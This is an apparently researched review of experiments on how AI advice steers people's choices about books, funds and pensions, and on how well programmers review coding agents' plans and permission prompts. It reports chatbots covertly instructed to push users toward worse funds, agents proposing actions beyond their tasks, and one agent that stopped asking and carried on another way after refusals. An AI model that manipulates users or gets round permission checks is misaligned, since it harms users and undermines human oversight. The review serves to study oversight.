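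Checking recommendations elsewhere is a stronger protection. WKBW's *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity but consumer trust still lags* cites a survey in which 86% of people who shop with AI said they verify its recommendations before buying. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online, so the experiment probably overstates how often the chatbots would succeed with people who read reviews. Still, a shopper who checks only the recommended watch may find good reviews and never learn that another watch has better ones.

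### Cheap books and a model with something to sell

The books were cheap, and participants cared little about them. About two thirds preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred two dollars, so the difference between their first and second choice must have been worth very little to most of them. In the survey that WKBW cites, 42% of online shoppers said they wouldn't trust an AI recommendation for anything over $25 without checking another source. The experiment can't show how people would respond to the same pitch for a $1,500 laptop or an investment fund.

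Many participants probably also had no particular book in mind. A reader looking for the third book in a series would be much harder to redirect, but many people who consult an AI planner don't yet know what they want either.

The persuasion also depended on instructions to sell, and many models will follow such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when the company running the chatbot gently encouraged them to. In the paper's own tests, the most effective user request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. No travellers chose flights in these tests, which measured only the models' recommendations.

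A planner that tries to give honest advice would probably describe the alternatives more fairly, which should weaken its influence. But it would also have an easier case to make, because it could argue for the plan that best fits the user's request, while the chatbots in the book experiment had to promote whichever book the lottery picked. None of these experiments tested that kind of argument, so the 52% figure could be too high or too low for an honest planner.

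## AI advice on pensions and index funds

Investment products allow a stricter test of AI recommendations than novels do, because researchers can make one product worse than another for every buyer. Someone who follows a chatbot's sales pitch for a novel may end up with a different book that is just as good. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about half of American and British adults report using AI for financial guidance, but calls it an open question whether people act on the answers. Experiments on index funds and workplace pensions suggest that many do, at least in part.

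### A fund that is worse whatever the market does

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked online participants to set up a savings plan in play money, with each unit worth a quarter of a penny. Participants received 100 units in each of six periods and chose a single amount, from 15 to 100 units, to invest every period. Units they didn't invest earned no interest. They saw the fees of two providers, whose funds tracked the same invented index, only after choosing this amount.

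- Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final balance.
- Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final balance.

Someone who invests *x* units per period ends up with (*x* − 2) × 0.91 × *G* from provider A and (*x* − 6) × 0.97 × *G* from provider B, where *G* is what one unit per period grows into over the six periods. *G* depends on the index but is the same for both funds, so it can't affect which one pays more.

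| Invested per period | Provider A, before growth | Provider B, before growth | Dominated fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 | B |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 | A |

Funds A and B pay the same when about 66.7 units are invested. Fund A is the better choice below that amount and fund B above it, whatever the investor's attitude to risk. Comparing the funds takes two subtractions and two multiplications, yet only 63.7% of the 300 participants without advice got it right.

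However, mistakes cost little. The index rose by 30% with a probability of 70% and otherwise fell by 10%, so someone who invested all 100 units lost about 22 units on average, or less than six pence, by picking the dominated fund. No one could lose more than about nine pence on average through their choice of fund. With real savings, a small difference in fees can add up to a large sum over 30 years, and some people would check the arithmetic more carefully.

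### Promoting the better fund and the worse one

Another 600 participants had to consult a chatbot before choosing. It ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and answered in at most three short sentences. Its instructions were to steer people subtly towards a randomly assigned provider if they asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided, but it received no arguments to use. Participants could send up to ten messages but most commonly sent one. They didn't know that the chatbot had a provider to promote.

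When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 87.2% of participants chose it, 23.6 percentage points more than without advice. When it promoted the dominated fund, 34.4% chose the better one, 29.3 points fewer than without advice. The steering effect, which is the difference between these two shares, is about 53 points.

In the simple model of steering, 53% of people followed whatever the chatbot recommended, and the other 47% chose the better fund 73% of the time. If that 47% would have chosen the same way without a chatbot, the followers would have been right only about 55% of the time on their own (29.3 divided by 52.8). That is little better than chance, so most of the followers seem to have had little idea which fund was better. The calculation also assumes that nobody deliberately chose against the recommendation.

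Most people without advice chose provider B regardless of how much they had invested. Of those for whom B was the better option, 87.7% chose it, as did 71.9% of those for whom it was the dominated option. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for the lowest management fee, which resembles a real fund's headline cost.

When a chatbot promoted A to people who should have chosen B, the share who chose correctly fell from 87.7% to about 48%. Greubel and colleagues conclude that even investors who choose well without advice are susceptible to biased advice. But many of these people probably chose B out of habit, so the fall is weaker evidence about people who understand the fees. Good advice helped most when that habit led to the wrong choice. Among people for whom A was better, the share who chose it rose from 28.1% to between 74% and 86% when a chatbot promoted it.

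### Being steered and deferring to better advice

Someone who moves their pension into riskier funds on an AI's advice may be right to do so, depending on how they feel about risk, but no attitude to risk can justify choosing a dominated fund. The chatbot also had no private information in the dominated fund's favour, since participants could see all the fees themselves. If they had followed the chatbot only after checking its reasons, promoting the dominated fund would have had little effect. Instead, promotion multiplied the odds that a participant would choose the promoted fund by about 3.3 when that fund was dominated, almost as much as when it was better (about 3.9).

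The participants who followed the chatbot's advice may have been reasonable to trust it. When the researchers asked the same model a neutral question about 1,000 investment amounts, it identified the better fund 99% of the time. Someone who expects a chatbot to get this kind of sum right will usually be correct, and participants had no hint that this one had been given a different goal. But trust that is usually sensible can still lead to a bad choice when somebody else sets the chatbot's goal. Participants' own checking gave them little protection, which matters if their approval is supposed to catch bad plans.

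People didn't notice much afterwards either. Their average satisfaction with the neutral chatbot's advice was 4.08 on a five-point scale when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the dominated one. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms screen for dominated recommendations, allowing a product that costs more than an equivalent one only if they document a reason specific to the client. This would catch clear-cut cases, but most plans differ in more than their fees, so few are strictly dominated.

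### A bank's chatbot and paid human advisers

Another 600 investors used the same chatbot, introduced as a service from their bank. They knew that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which provider they chose. Other investors chatted with a human adviser who earned £2.50 if they chose the provider the adviser had to promote.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the dominated one | Steering effect |
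|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Professional human adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |
| Lay human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |

Greubel and colleagues had expected people to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot, but its steering effect was slightly larger. The margin of error on the difference is about nine points either way, so the bank's interest could still have weakened the effect by up to about seven points. Participants never learned which provider would earn the bank its bonus, which may be one reason the bank's interest didn't weaken the effect more. Suspicious investors couldn't tell in which direction to correct the advice. However, "Sponsored" labels that showed readers which books a chatbot was promoting had no clear effect either.

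Lay advisers steered people much less than the chatbots did. Professional advisers came closer to the chatbots, but only 200 investors talked to one, and those advisers reported their own profession. The groups also took part on different days and came from different mixes of countries, although adjusting for people's characteristics hardly changed the comparison with lay advisers.

Investors sent about as many messages to human advisers as to chatbots, so longer conversations don't explain the chatbots' advantage. Both kinds of adviser mostly argued from the fees. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate each transcript for persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it who the adviser was. It gave the chatbots an average of 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Controlling for these ratings reduced the chatbots' advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2, but the advantage was 6.3 points when the analysis also controlled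 for style of language. The model was partly rating its own writing and may have favoured it, but ratings from a different company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. Better arguments are therefore a plausible explanation, but people may also have trusted an AI more with a calculation.

### Eleven products and two AI portfolios

Most pension choices have no dominated option and no single right answer. Hongseok Choi, Kim and colleagues studied such a choice in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who invest their own workplace pensions. Participants divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risk. They then saw an AI's portfolio beside their own and entered a final allocation. They received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (roughly 40 cents to $20), based on a simulation of how their portfolio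 would grow until they turned 60.

Half of the participants saw a bold portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. Both were leading models in spring 2024, when the experiment took place, and both were given the same product table. The bold portfolio had 30% in one of the riskiest products, while the cautious one had 40% in the two safest. The bold portfolio's expected return was 3.1 percentage points higher, but it was also considerably riskier, so neither was better on both return and risk.

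To measure pass-through, the fraction of the gap in the advice that shows up in final choices, the researchers gave each portfolio a position on a line between the two recommendations:

position = Σ(*b* − *c*)(*p* − *c*) ÷ Σ(*b* − *c*)²

Here *b*, *c* and *p* are the percentages allocated to a product in the bold portfolio, the cautious portfolio and the participant's portfolio, and each sum covers all eleven products. The cautious portfolio is at 0 and the bold one is at 1. Someone who put everything into the safest product would be at −0.44, beyond the cautious portfolio.

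The pass-through is the difference between the two groups' average final positions, adjusted for where people started. It was 37%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%. Seeing one model's bold portfolio instead of the other's cautious one led people to hold 13.7 percentage points more in high-risk products, but had no detectable effect on how much extra return they could expect for each unit of risk.

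This pass-through is more than twice the 15% or 16% in the experiments on default saving rates, even though the AI's portfolio was only a recommendation. The result shows that advice can have a sizeable effect without a default, but it doesn't prove that advice is stronger than a default, because the people and tasks were different.

### Why most people went half way

After seeing the AI's portfolio, 81% of participants changed their own. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average they moved about halfway there.

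Like an approval rate, the 95% overstates how far the AI steered people. From many participants' starting points, the two AI portfolios lay in broadly the same direction, so moving towards one usually meant moving towards the other. On average, people even ended up slightly closer to the recommendation they never saw. Comparing the two groups removes this shared movement, so the 37% is better evidence of influence.

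Half the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the AI's portfolio. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a small loss of influence to a gain of about 22 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The paragraph explained in general terms how the portfolio balanced risk and return, without discussing or criticizing the participant's own allocation. The shopping chatbots, by contrast, tailored their descriptions to the reader and undersold the alternatives.

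Overconfidence may have limited the AI's influence. After making their final decision, 27% of participants said their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly said this moved about 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios just as much, but less of the change was toward the AI's portfolio. Because they were asked after deciding, some may have been justifying their choice.

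### Comparing 53 points with 37%

For a choice between two options, pass-through and the steering effect are the same, so the two results are on the same scale. But the experiments differ in many ways, so the results don't by themselves show that a conversation steers people more than a static recommendation. Some of these differences can be tested against other evidence.

AI advice probably has less effect on people who have already committed to an answer. The Korean employees had already built a portfolio and saw it next to the AI's, while the fund investors consulted the chatbot before they chose. Hongseok Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who received advice gave too much weight to their own first judgement.

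Lay advisers who chatted with investors about the same two funds had a steering effect of 31 points, less than the 37% from a table of numbers, so conversation alone doesn't explain the gap. If conversation is part of the reason, who is talking and what they write also seem to matter.

Pension savers could also compromise by moving only some of their money, but an investor choosing a fund provider who found the chatbot's case only slightly stronger had to move all of it. This could make the fund experiment's effect larger or smaller, depending on how many people were close to undecided.

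Prior preferences may matter too. Pension savers often have some idea of how much risk they want, but hardly anyone has a settled preference between a charge per payment and a charge on the final balance. The chatbot was also a newer model instructed to persuade, while the Korean recommendations were the models' ordinary answers to a request for a portfolio. The age of the 2024 models matters less than it would in a conversation, because participants mostly saw a column of percentages. Current models might recommend quite different portfolios, but they would have little chance to be more persuasive in that format.

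These differences all occur together, so the data can't show how much each contributes. A single experiment could separate several of them. It would offer every investor the same two funds, and randomly vary whether they choose before seeing any advice and whether the advice comes in a conversation or in writing.

### Bank customers and real savings

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran an experiment at two branches of a large German savings bank in 2021. They gave 130 customers €100 for each of ten loans and asked whether they would invest it. Customers decided once alone and again after receiving advice, and a lottery determined who would be paid according to one of their decisions. One group received advice from an AI that predicted loan defaults, and a second from a banker who had seen the AI's assessment. A third group received the banker's advice without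 learning that AI had been involved.

On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave the same advice, customers' final decisions matched it 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79.2% when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice, a banker's involvement raised the match rate by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21.3 points for the riskier loans and too small to distinguish from chance for the safer ones. Each loan involved the same €100, so this gap seems to come from uncertainty rather than higher stakes.

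Some customers would have made the same decision without advice, so the 68.3% doesn't measure how much the advice steered them. The difference between the groups is better evidence because the kind of advice each customer received was random. This difference seems to conflict with the fund experiment, in which chatbots steered people more than humans did. But on those four loans the bank's customers saw identical advice under different names, while the chatbots and humans in the fund experiment also wrote their own arguments. People may trust a human source more and still find a chatbot's arguments more convincing. Attitudes may also have changed since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Greubel and colleagues cite a more recent experiment by Merkle in which people were more likely to follow ChatGPT's investment advice than a financial professional's.

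There is less evidence about people's own savings. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes research by Bräuer on a robo-adviser, an online service that builds and manages portfolios automatically. Customers who had previously held only shares stayed at its default of 50% in shares, and first-time investors were the least likely to change it. Nobody received a different default for comparison, so some of these customers may have wanted that mix anyway. Choukhmane and colleagues also mention early findings by Moss, Wegner and Zechman that users of an AI investment adviser act on its recommendations. Those who intervened more had worse returns for the risk they took, but they may have differed from other users in other ways.

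Recommendations can also influence people simply by getting them to look at their savings. *Do robots make us better investors?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, argues that a robo-advice service's alerts mattered at least as much as what it recommended, because they prompted investors to reconsider their investments. In simulations, results were only slightly better when the robot rebalanced everything automatically. Some of the changes people make after AI advice may therefore be choices they had put off.

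The effect of pass-through also depends on how much the advice differs between people. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated a lifetime of following GPT-5.2's advice and found that wealth at age 60 was around 5% higher when men wrote the requests than when women did, partly because the model recommended more shares to men. If only 37% of that difference reached people's choices, the gap would be nearer 2%. But the 37% figure comes from a single recommendation. Someone who moved half the remaining distance towards the same advice every year would cover seven eighths of the original distance in three years, so repeated advice could gain influence over time, whereas a pension default tends to lose it.

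## Coding agents: approving plans and single actions

A programmer working with a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands, may have to approve dozens of proposals in an afternoon, while someone who takes AI advice on a pension may make one decision and leave it for years. Many programmers treat these approvals as a safeguard. In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 63% said they require approval or warnings before an agent does anything risky.

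### Plans and permission prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks users to approve both whole plans and single actions. In "plan mode", the agent explores the project and describes the changes it would make before making any. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can then approve the plan and let the agent work without routine interruptions, approve it but check each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. Users can also edit the plan themselves in a text editor.

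A permission prompt covers much less than a plan. The agent shows the user a command it proposes to run, such as one that installs software or deletes a folder, and waits for the user to allow or refuse it.

Approving a plan mostly means deciding what to build, while approving single actions means deciding how to build it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each user message led to around ten actions by the agent.

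### Why users reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex and pay more attention to plans. Other differences between plans and prompts could also account for much of the gap.

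Most commands are routine and deserve approval. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of prompts, and a user who approves every prompt without reading it approves 100%. An approval rate of 97% is therefore very weak evidence of how closely users read the prompts, much as officials' low override rates are weak evidence of how much a risk score influences them.

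Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better one. If a user sends a plan back twice and accepts the third version, two of the three decisions are rejections, even if the final plan closely resembles the first. Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans led to an accepted revision. There is less to revise in a single command, and refusing it may not stop what the agent was trying to do. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way.

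People also tend to use plans for decisions that need discussion. *Plan Mode*, xAI's documentation for another coding agent, recommends plans for ambiguous or high-impact work and advises skipping them for obvious fixes. Many users who see a plan asked for it, whereas a permission prompt interrupts them.

Plans are also easier to understand than single actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so users who couldn't tell had little basis for refusing it. The paper's example is a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains.

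Either a plan or a single action can have the higher stakes. A plan affects more of the project, which could make people read it more carefully, but a single command can erase a database, and a plan may cover only the layout of a web page. Programmers' reports of whether they review more closely when the stakes are higher are also mixed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action. They may have other checks in place, but the result fits the evidence from insurance and anchoring that higher stakes don't reliably make people harder to steer.

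The 97% also leaves out many of the least cautious decisions, because actions that go ahead without a prompt don't count as approvals. In the same post, Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

Testing whether people read permission prompts requires planting a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it.

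Testers stopped the command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Prompts come up more often than plans, which is likely one reason people check them less carefully.

But fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have already had a habit of clicking "approve" from other work, or they may not have understood the command. Fatigue may not explain the decline either, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random.

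Testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because a bad command in the test environment couldn't damage a project they cared about. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

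Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. A week after publishing these figures, it began changing Claude Code's default so that a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews actions. The new default first applied to individual and team subscribers, and Anthropic has since extended it to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The sample is large and the test simple, so the low rate is hard to dismiss, but an independent test on programmers' own projects would be more convincing. Anthropic conceded, when it first described the automated check, that the change is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

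The switch changes the default, so the number of people who keep the new setting will be poor evidence of how many prefer it.

### What programmers say about their own reviewing

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that programmers may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a system that learns from those approvals could wrongly treat them as preferences.

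Developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check an agent's actions carefully. Among developers who said they closely review most or all of the code an agent writes, Wu and colleagues found that 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance. Relying on a later code review makes sense for a badly written function, which the programmer can fix, but not for a leaked password, which may leave no trace in the code.

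The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. But Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of what looks like fatigue may therefore be a switch to supervising differently, by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That can work well for mistakes that develop slowly, but a single destructive command may finish before anyone reacts.

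### Plausible plans with mistakes in them

People may send plans back often and still miss the flawed ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well 248 people judged plans for six everyday tasks in a simulation. An agent based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, wrote a numbered plan for each task and then carried it out. Three of the six plans were flawed.

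About half the participants (121) could edit the plans, and 104 of them changed at least one. Together they deleted, added or split steps 703 times across 726 plans. A person could change the same plan several times, so these totals don't show what share of plans people edited.

The other 127 participants couldn't edit the plans, so they all judged the same ones. The table shows how many of them trusted each plan to give a correct result, calculated from how often their trust matched the plan's quality.

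| Task | Perceived risk | Plan | Trusted the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | High | Flawed | 84% |
| Pay a credit card bill | High | Flawed | 84% |
| Book a TV repair | High | Flawed | 94% |
| Set alarms | Low | Correct | 95% |
| Book flights | Low | Correct | 86% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Low | Correct | 81% |

On average, 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the correct ones. He et al. suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right. That is plausible, but the experiment had no poorly structured plans for comparison.

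Some of this trust was reasonable, because a flawed plan didn't always lead to a wrong result. The credit card plan worked 78% of the time when the agent carried it out without human involvement. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency task. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in one step, and the tutorial had explained that the agent could perform only one action per step. The unedited plan never produced the right result, yet 84% of people trusted it. Even among participants who could edit it, only 10% to 13% got both transactions done correctly.

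Editing also made the correct plans worse on average. When people couldn't edit the alarm plan, the agent set the alarms correctly 89% to 95% of the time, depending on whether people also supervised the execution. This fell to 75% to 82% when they could edit it. A high rejection or edit rate therefore doesn't show that people are catching mistakes, since they may be introducing new ones.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of risk, because all three high-risk tasks had flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones. Trust was no lower on the high-risk tasks, even though greater risk and worse plans should both have made people more suspicious. Participants who saw a task as riskier tended to trust its plan less, but doubts about the plan may have made the task seem risky. The only real money involved was a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. Today's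 models make fewer mistakes of this kind, though the mistakes that remain could be harder to spot.

### Actions nobody asked for

Checking a plan for a technical flaw is difficult, but most people can judge whether an assistant should buy them an airport lounge pass. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them.

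The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the extra ones. They clearly told the two apart, unlike the participants who judged GPT-3.5's plans. Plain descriptions of familiar actions may have helped, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

Approval of the extra actions ranged from 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling to 88% for calling the airport to confirm a flight. The other five each got 32% to 35%. Without the airport call, the average falls from 40% to 32%. Approving an extra action isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone may like the idea of travel insurance once they see it.

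Another 35 people first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The rules were meant to settle decisions in advance, but people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about.

That figure leaves out actions that "never" rules had already blocked, which may inflate it. With those included, 60% of all extra actions still went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided everything as it came up. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference, because people with rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18. They may have felt that their rules had already screened the actions, but the experiment didn't test this. Some of the group joined after random assignment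 had ended, although Yan found a similar difference among the people assigned at random.

The same experiment gives a more direct sign that a proposal can change what people accept. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want the agent to handle some example actions. People with rules later approved 24 of the 56 prompts (43%) for an extra action they had said the agent should never take. The sample is small, and people may have given the earlier questions little thought or found the action more reasonable in context. But the prompts described the actions without recommending them, so an agent that also argued for its proposals might get more approvals.

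### Twenty choices in one plan

A plan can contain many choices, but the user approves or rejects it as a whole. Suppose a hairdresser asks a coding agent for a booking website, and the agent proposes a plan in which it makes 20 choices the request left open, such as which database to use, whether to send reminders and how long to keep customers' phone numbers. The hairdresser examines three of them. People follow the proposal regardless of its content in 40% of the choices they examine, and decide for themselves in the rest.

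The hairdresser examines a share of 3/20 and decides independently on 60% of that share, so the agent settles the remainder:

1 − (3/20) × 0.6 = 0.91

The agent therefore settles 91% of the choices: the 17 the hairdresser never looked at plus, on average, 1.2 of the other three. Even if the hairdresser decided those three independently, the agent would settle 85%. If the hairdresser examined all 20 and remained just as easy to steer, the agent would settle only 40%. In this example, how much the user reads matters more than how well they resist the proposal.

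The hairdresser could still get a good website despite the 91%. The agent may have chosen what the hairdresser would have wanted, and many of the choices may not matter to them. If the three choices they examined were the most important, the hairdresser may have controlled most of what they care about. But people can easily overlook a choice whose consequences come later. A hairdresser is likely to have views on reminders, but may not think about how long to keep phone numbers until someone steals them.

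Rejecting the plan might not change the result much. If the hairdresser sends it back because they don't want reminders, the log records a rejection, but the next version may keep the other 19 choices. Claude Code's 39% rejection rate could therefore occur even if the agent settles nine tenths of the choices in its plans. The rate also doesn't show which choices users examined, so they could still be controlling everything important.

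The finding that users make about 70% of planning decisions doesn't settle the matter either. That figure includes decisions users made in their original requests, and a model reading the transcript may miss choices that nobody discussed. A more direct test would randomly vary individual choices within the plan. Half of users could get a plan that keeps phone numbers for one year, and the other half an otherwise identical plan that keeps them for ten. The researcher would check how long the finished websites keep the numbers. Repeating this for many choices would show how often the agent's proposal determines what gets built, including in parts of the plan users never read.

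## Changes to the interface that strengthen or weaken a recommendation

Designers can decide whether to preselect a plan, how quickly people can approve it, and whether people see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. But no interface can make the hairdresser care about all 20 choices in the plan.

Less steering can lead to worse choices. In the earlier example of an AI that picks the better of two plans 90% of the time, an interface that cuts the share of people who follow the AI from 50% to 30% lowers the group's success rate from 75% to 69%. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same interface raises the success rate from 50% to 54%. An ideal change would make people less likely to follow bad advice without reducing how often they follow good advice.

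### Removing the default and slowing people down

Requiring an active choice ends a default's influence by removing the default. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied an employer where pension enrolment was 28 percentage points higher when new staff had to pick a saving rate. In their model, forcing a choice is the best policy when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things. Financial illiteracy favours automatic enrolment instead, presumably because people who don't understand the options gain little from having to pick one.

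By the same logic, a travel planner should probably make people choose between a beach and a city, while a coding agent should preselect secure settings for a user who doesn't know about encryption. The way options are presented can still influence an active choice. Nobody in the book experiment had a default, but about half of the readers who got a sales pitch still followed it.

Giving people more time can weaken a default without removing it. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) gave people ten cents and asked whether they would donate it to charity. The default was to donate for some people and to keep the money for others. Some had two seconds to decide, while others had as long as they liked. The figures below pool all their experiments, which included 2,359 people.

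| Time to decide | Donated when donating was the default | Donated when keeping the money was the default | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| No limit | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

In two of the experiments, people with no time limit took only about six seconds on average, so a few seconds seem to make most of the difference.

The two-second limit probably exaggerates the effect of hurried thinking. In one experiment, people with the limit took 2.0 seconds on average, with hardly any variation, which suggests that many were still on the page when time ran out. The default may have taken effect because they hadn't clicked the alternative in time. White and colleagues point out that people with the limit didn't report feeling much less able to decide than people without it. In another experiment, which had no limit, the default favoured donation only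 among people who decided in under 1.6 seconds, but people who decide quickly may differ from others in many ways.

Extra time seems to help less once people are already thinking. In the light-bulb experiment, the default had the same effect on people who took about 20 seconds as on those who took about a minute. A short delay could therefore be most useful for permission prompts, which people can approve almost instantly. A three-second delay would add five minutes a day for someone who approves 100 prompts, and they might look at another window while they wait.

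### Telling people about the influence

Telling people how a default is meant to influence them takes little effort, but it doesn't seem to weaken the default much. In 2016, Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar reported seven experiments on this kind of disclosure. People who were told thought the default was fairer, but it steered them about as much. They still thought mostly of reasons to choose it, as Query Theory would predict, and didn't know how to correct for that. Asking people to put their own preferences into words was better at weakening the default. In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found that a default raised contributions to climate protection, and that explaining its influence or purpose made no significant difference.

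One of the donation experiments gives a more hopeful result, though it disclosed the time limit rather than the purpose of the default. Among people with two seconds to decide, the default's effect was 65 percentage points for those who didn't know about the limit and 46 points for those who did. White and colleagues suggest that people who knew tried to correct for being rushed, but they may also just have been ready to click.

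A warning about an AI's recommendation has the same limitation as a warning about a default. Readers who learned from the "Sponsored" labels that a chatbot was promoting a particular book still had to work out how much of its praise to discount.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If people tend to think first of reasons for the option they saw first, it might help to have them reach their own view before they see the AI's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. An AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results along with the X-ray. The other eight had to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's results and could then revise it.

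| | Saw the AI's results at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Jump in reported findings at the 60% cutoff | 24 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy overall | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

*Only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

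The jump at the cutoff is the best measure of steering here, because a finding that scores 59% looks much like one that scores 61%, but only the second gets a flag. Having radiologists decide before they saw the flag cut its influence by about half and took no extra time. They became less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so both groups would have done better by following it more often.

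The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, even though they had disagreed with the AI far more often than that. Deciding first therefore seems to protect people mainly by making them stick to their own answer, whether or not it is right.

For findings that needed immediate care, it made little difference whether radiologists saw the AI's results immediately or decided first. They reported 67% of the flagged findings when they saw the results immediately and 65% when they decided first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists already checked the urgent ones carefully. This is weak evidence, because the study had 19 participants and the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

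A larger experiment with a simpler task had a similar result. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI gave suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, while others saw it only after answering, clicking a button or waiting 30 seconds.

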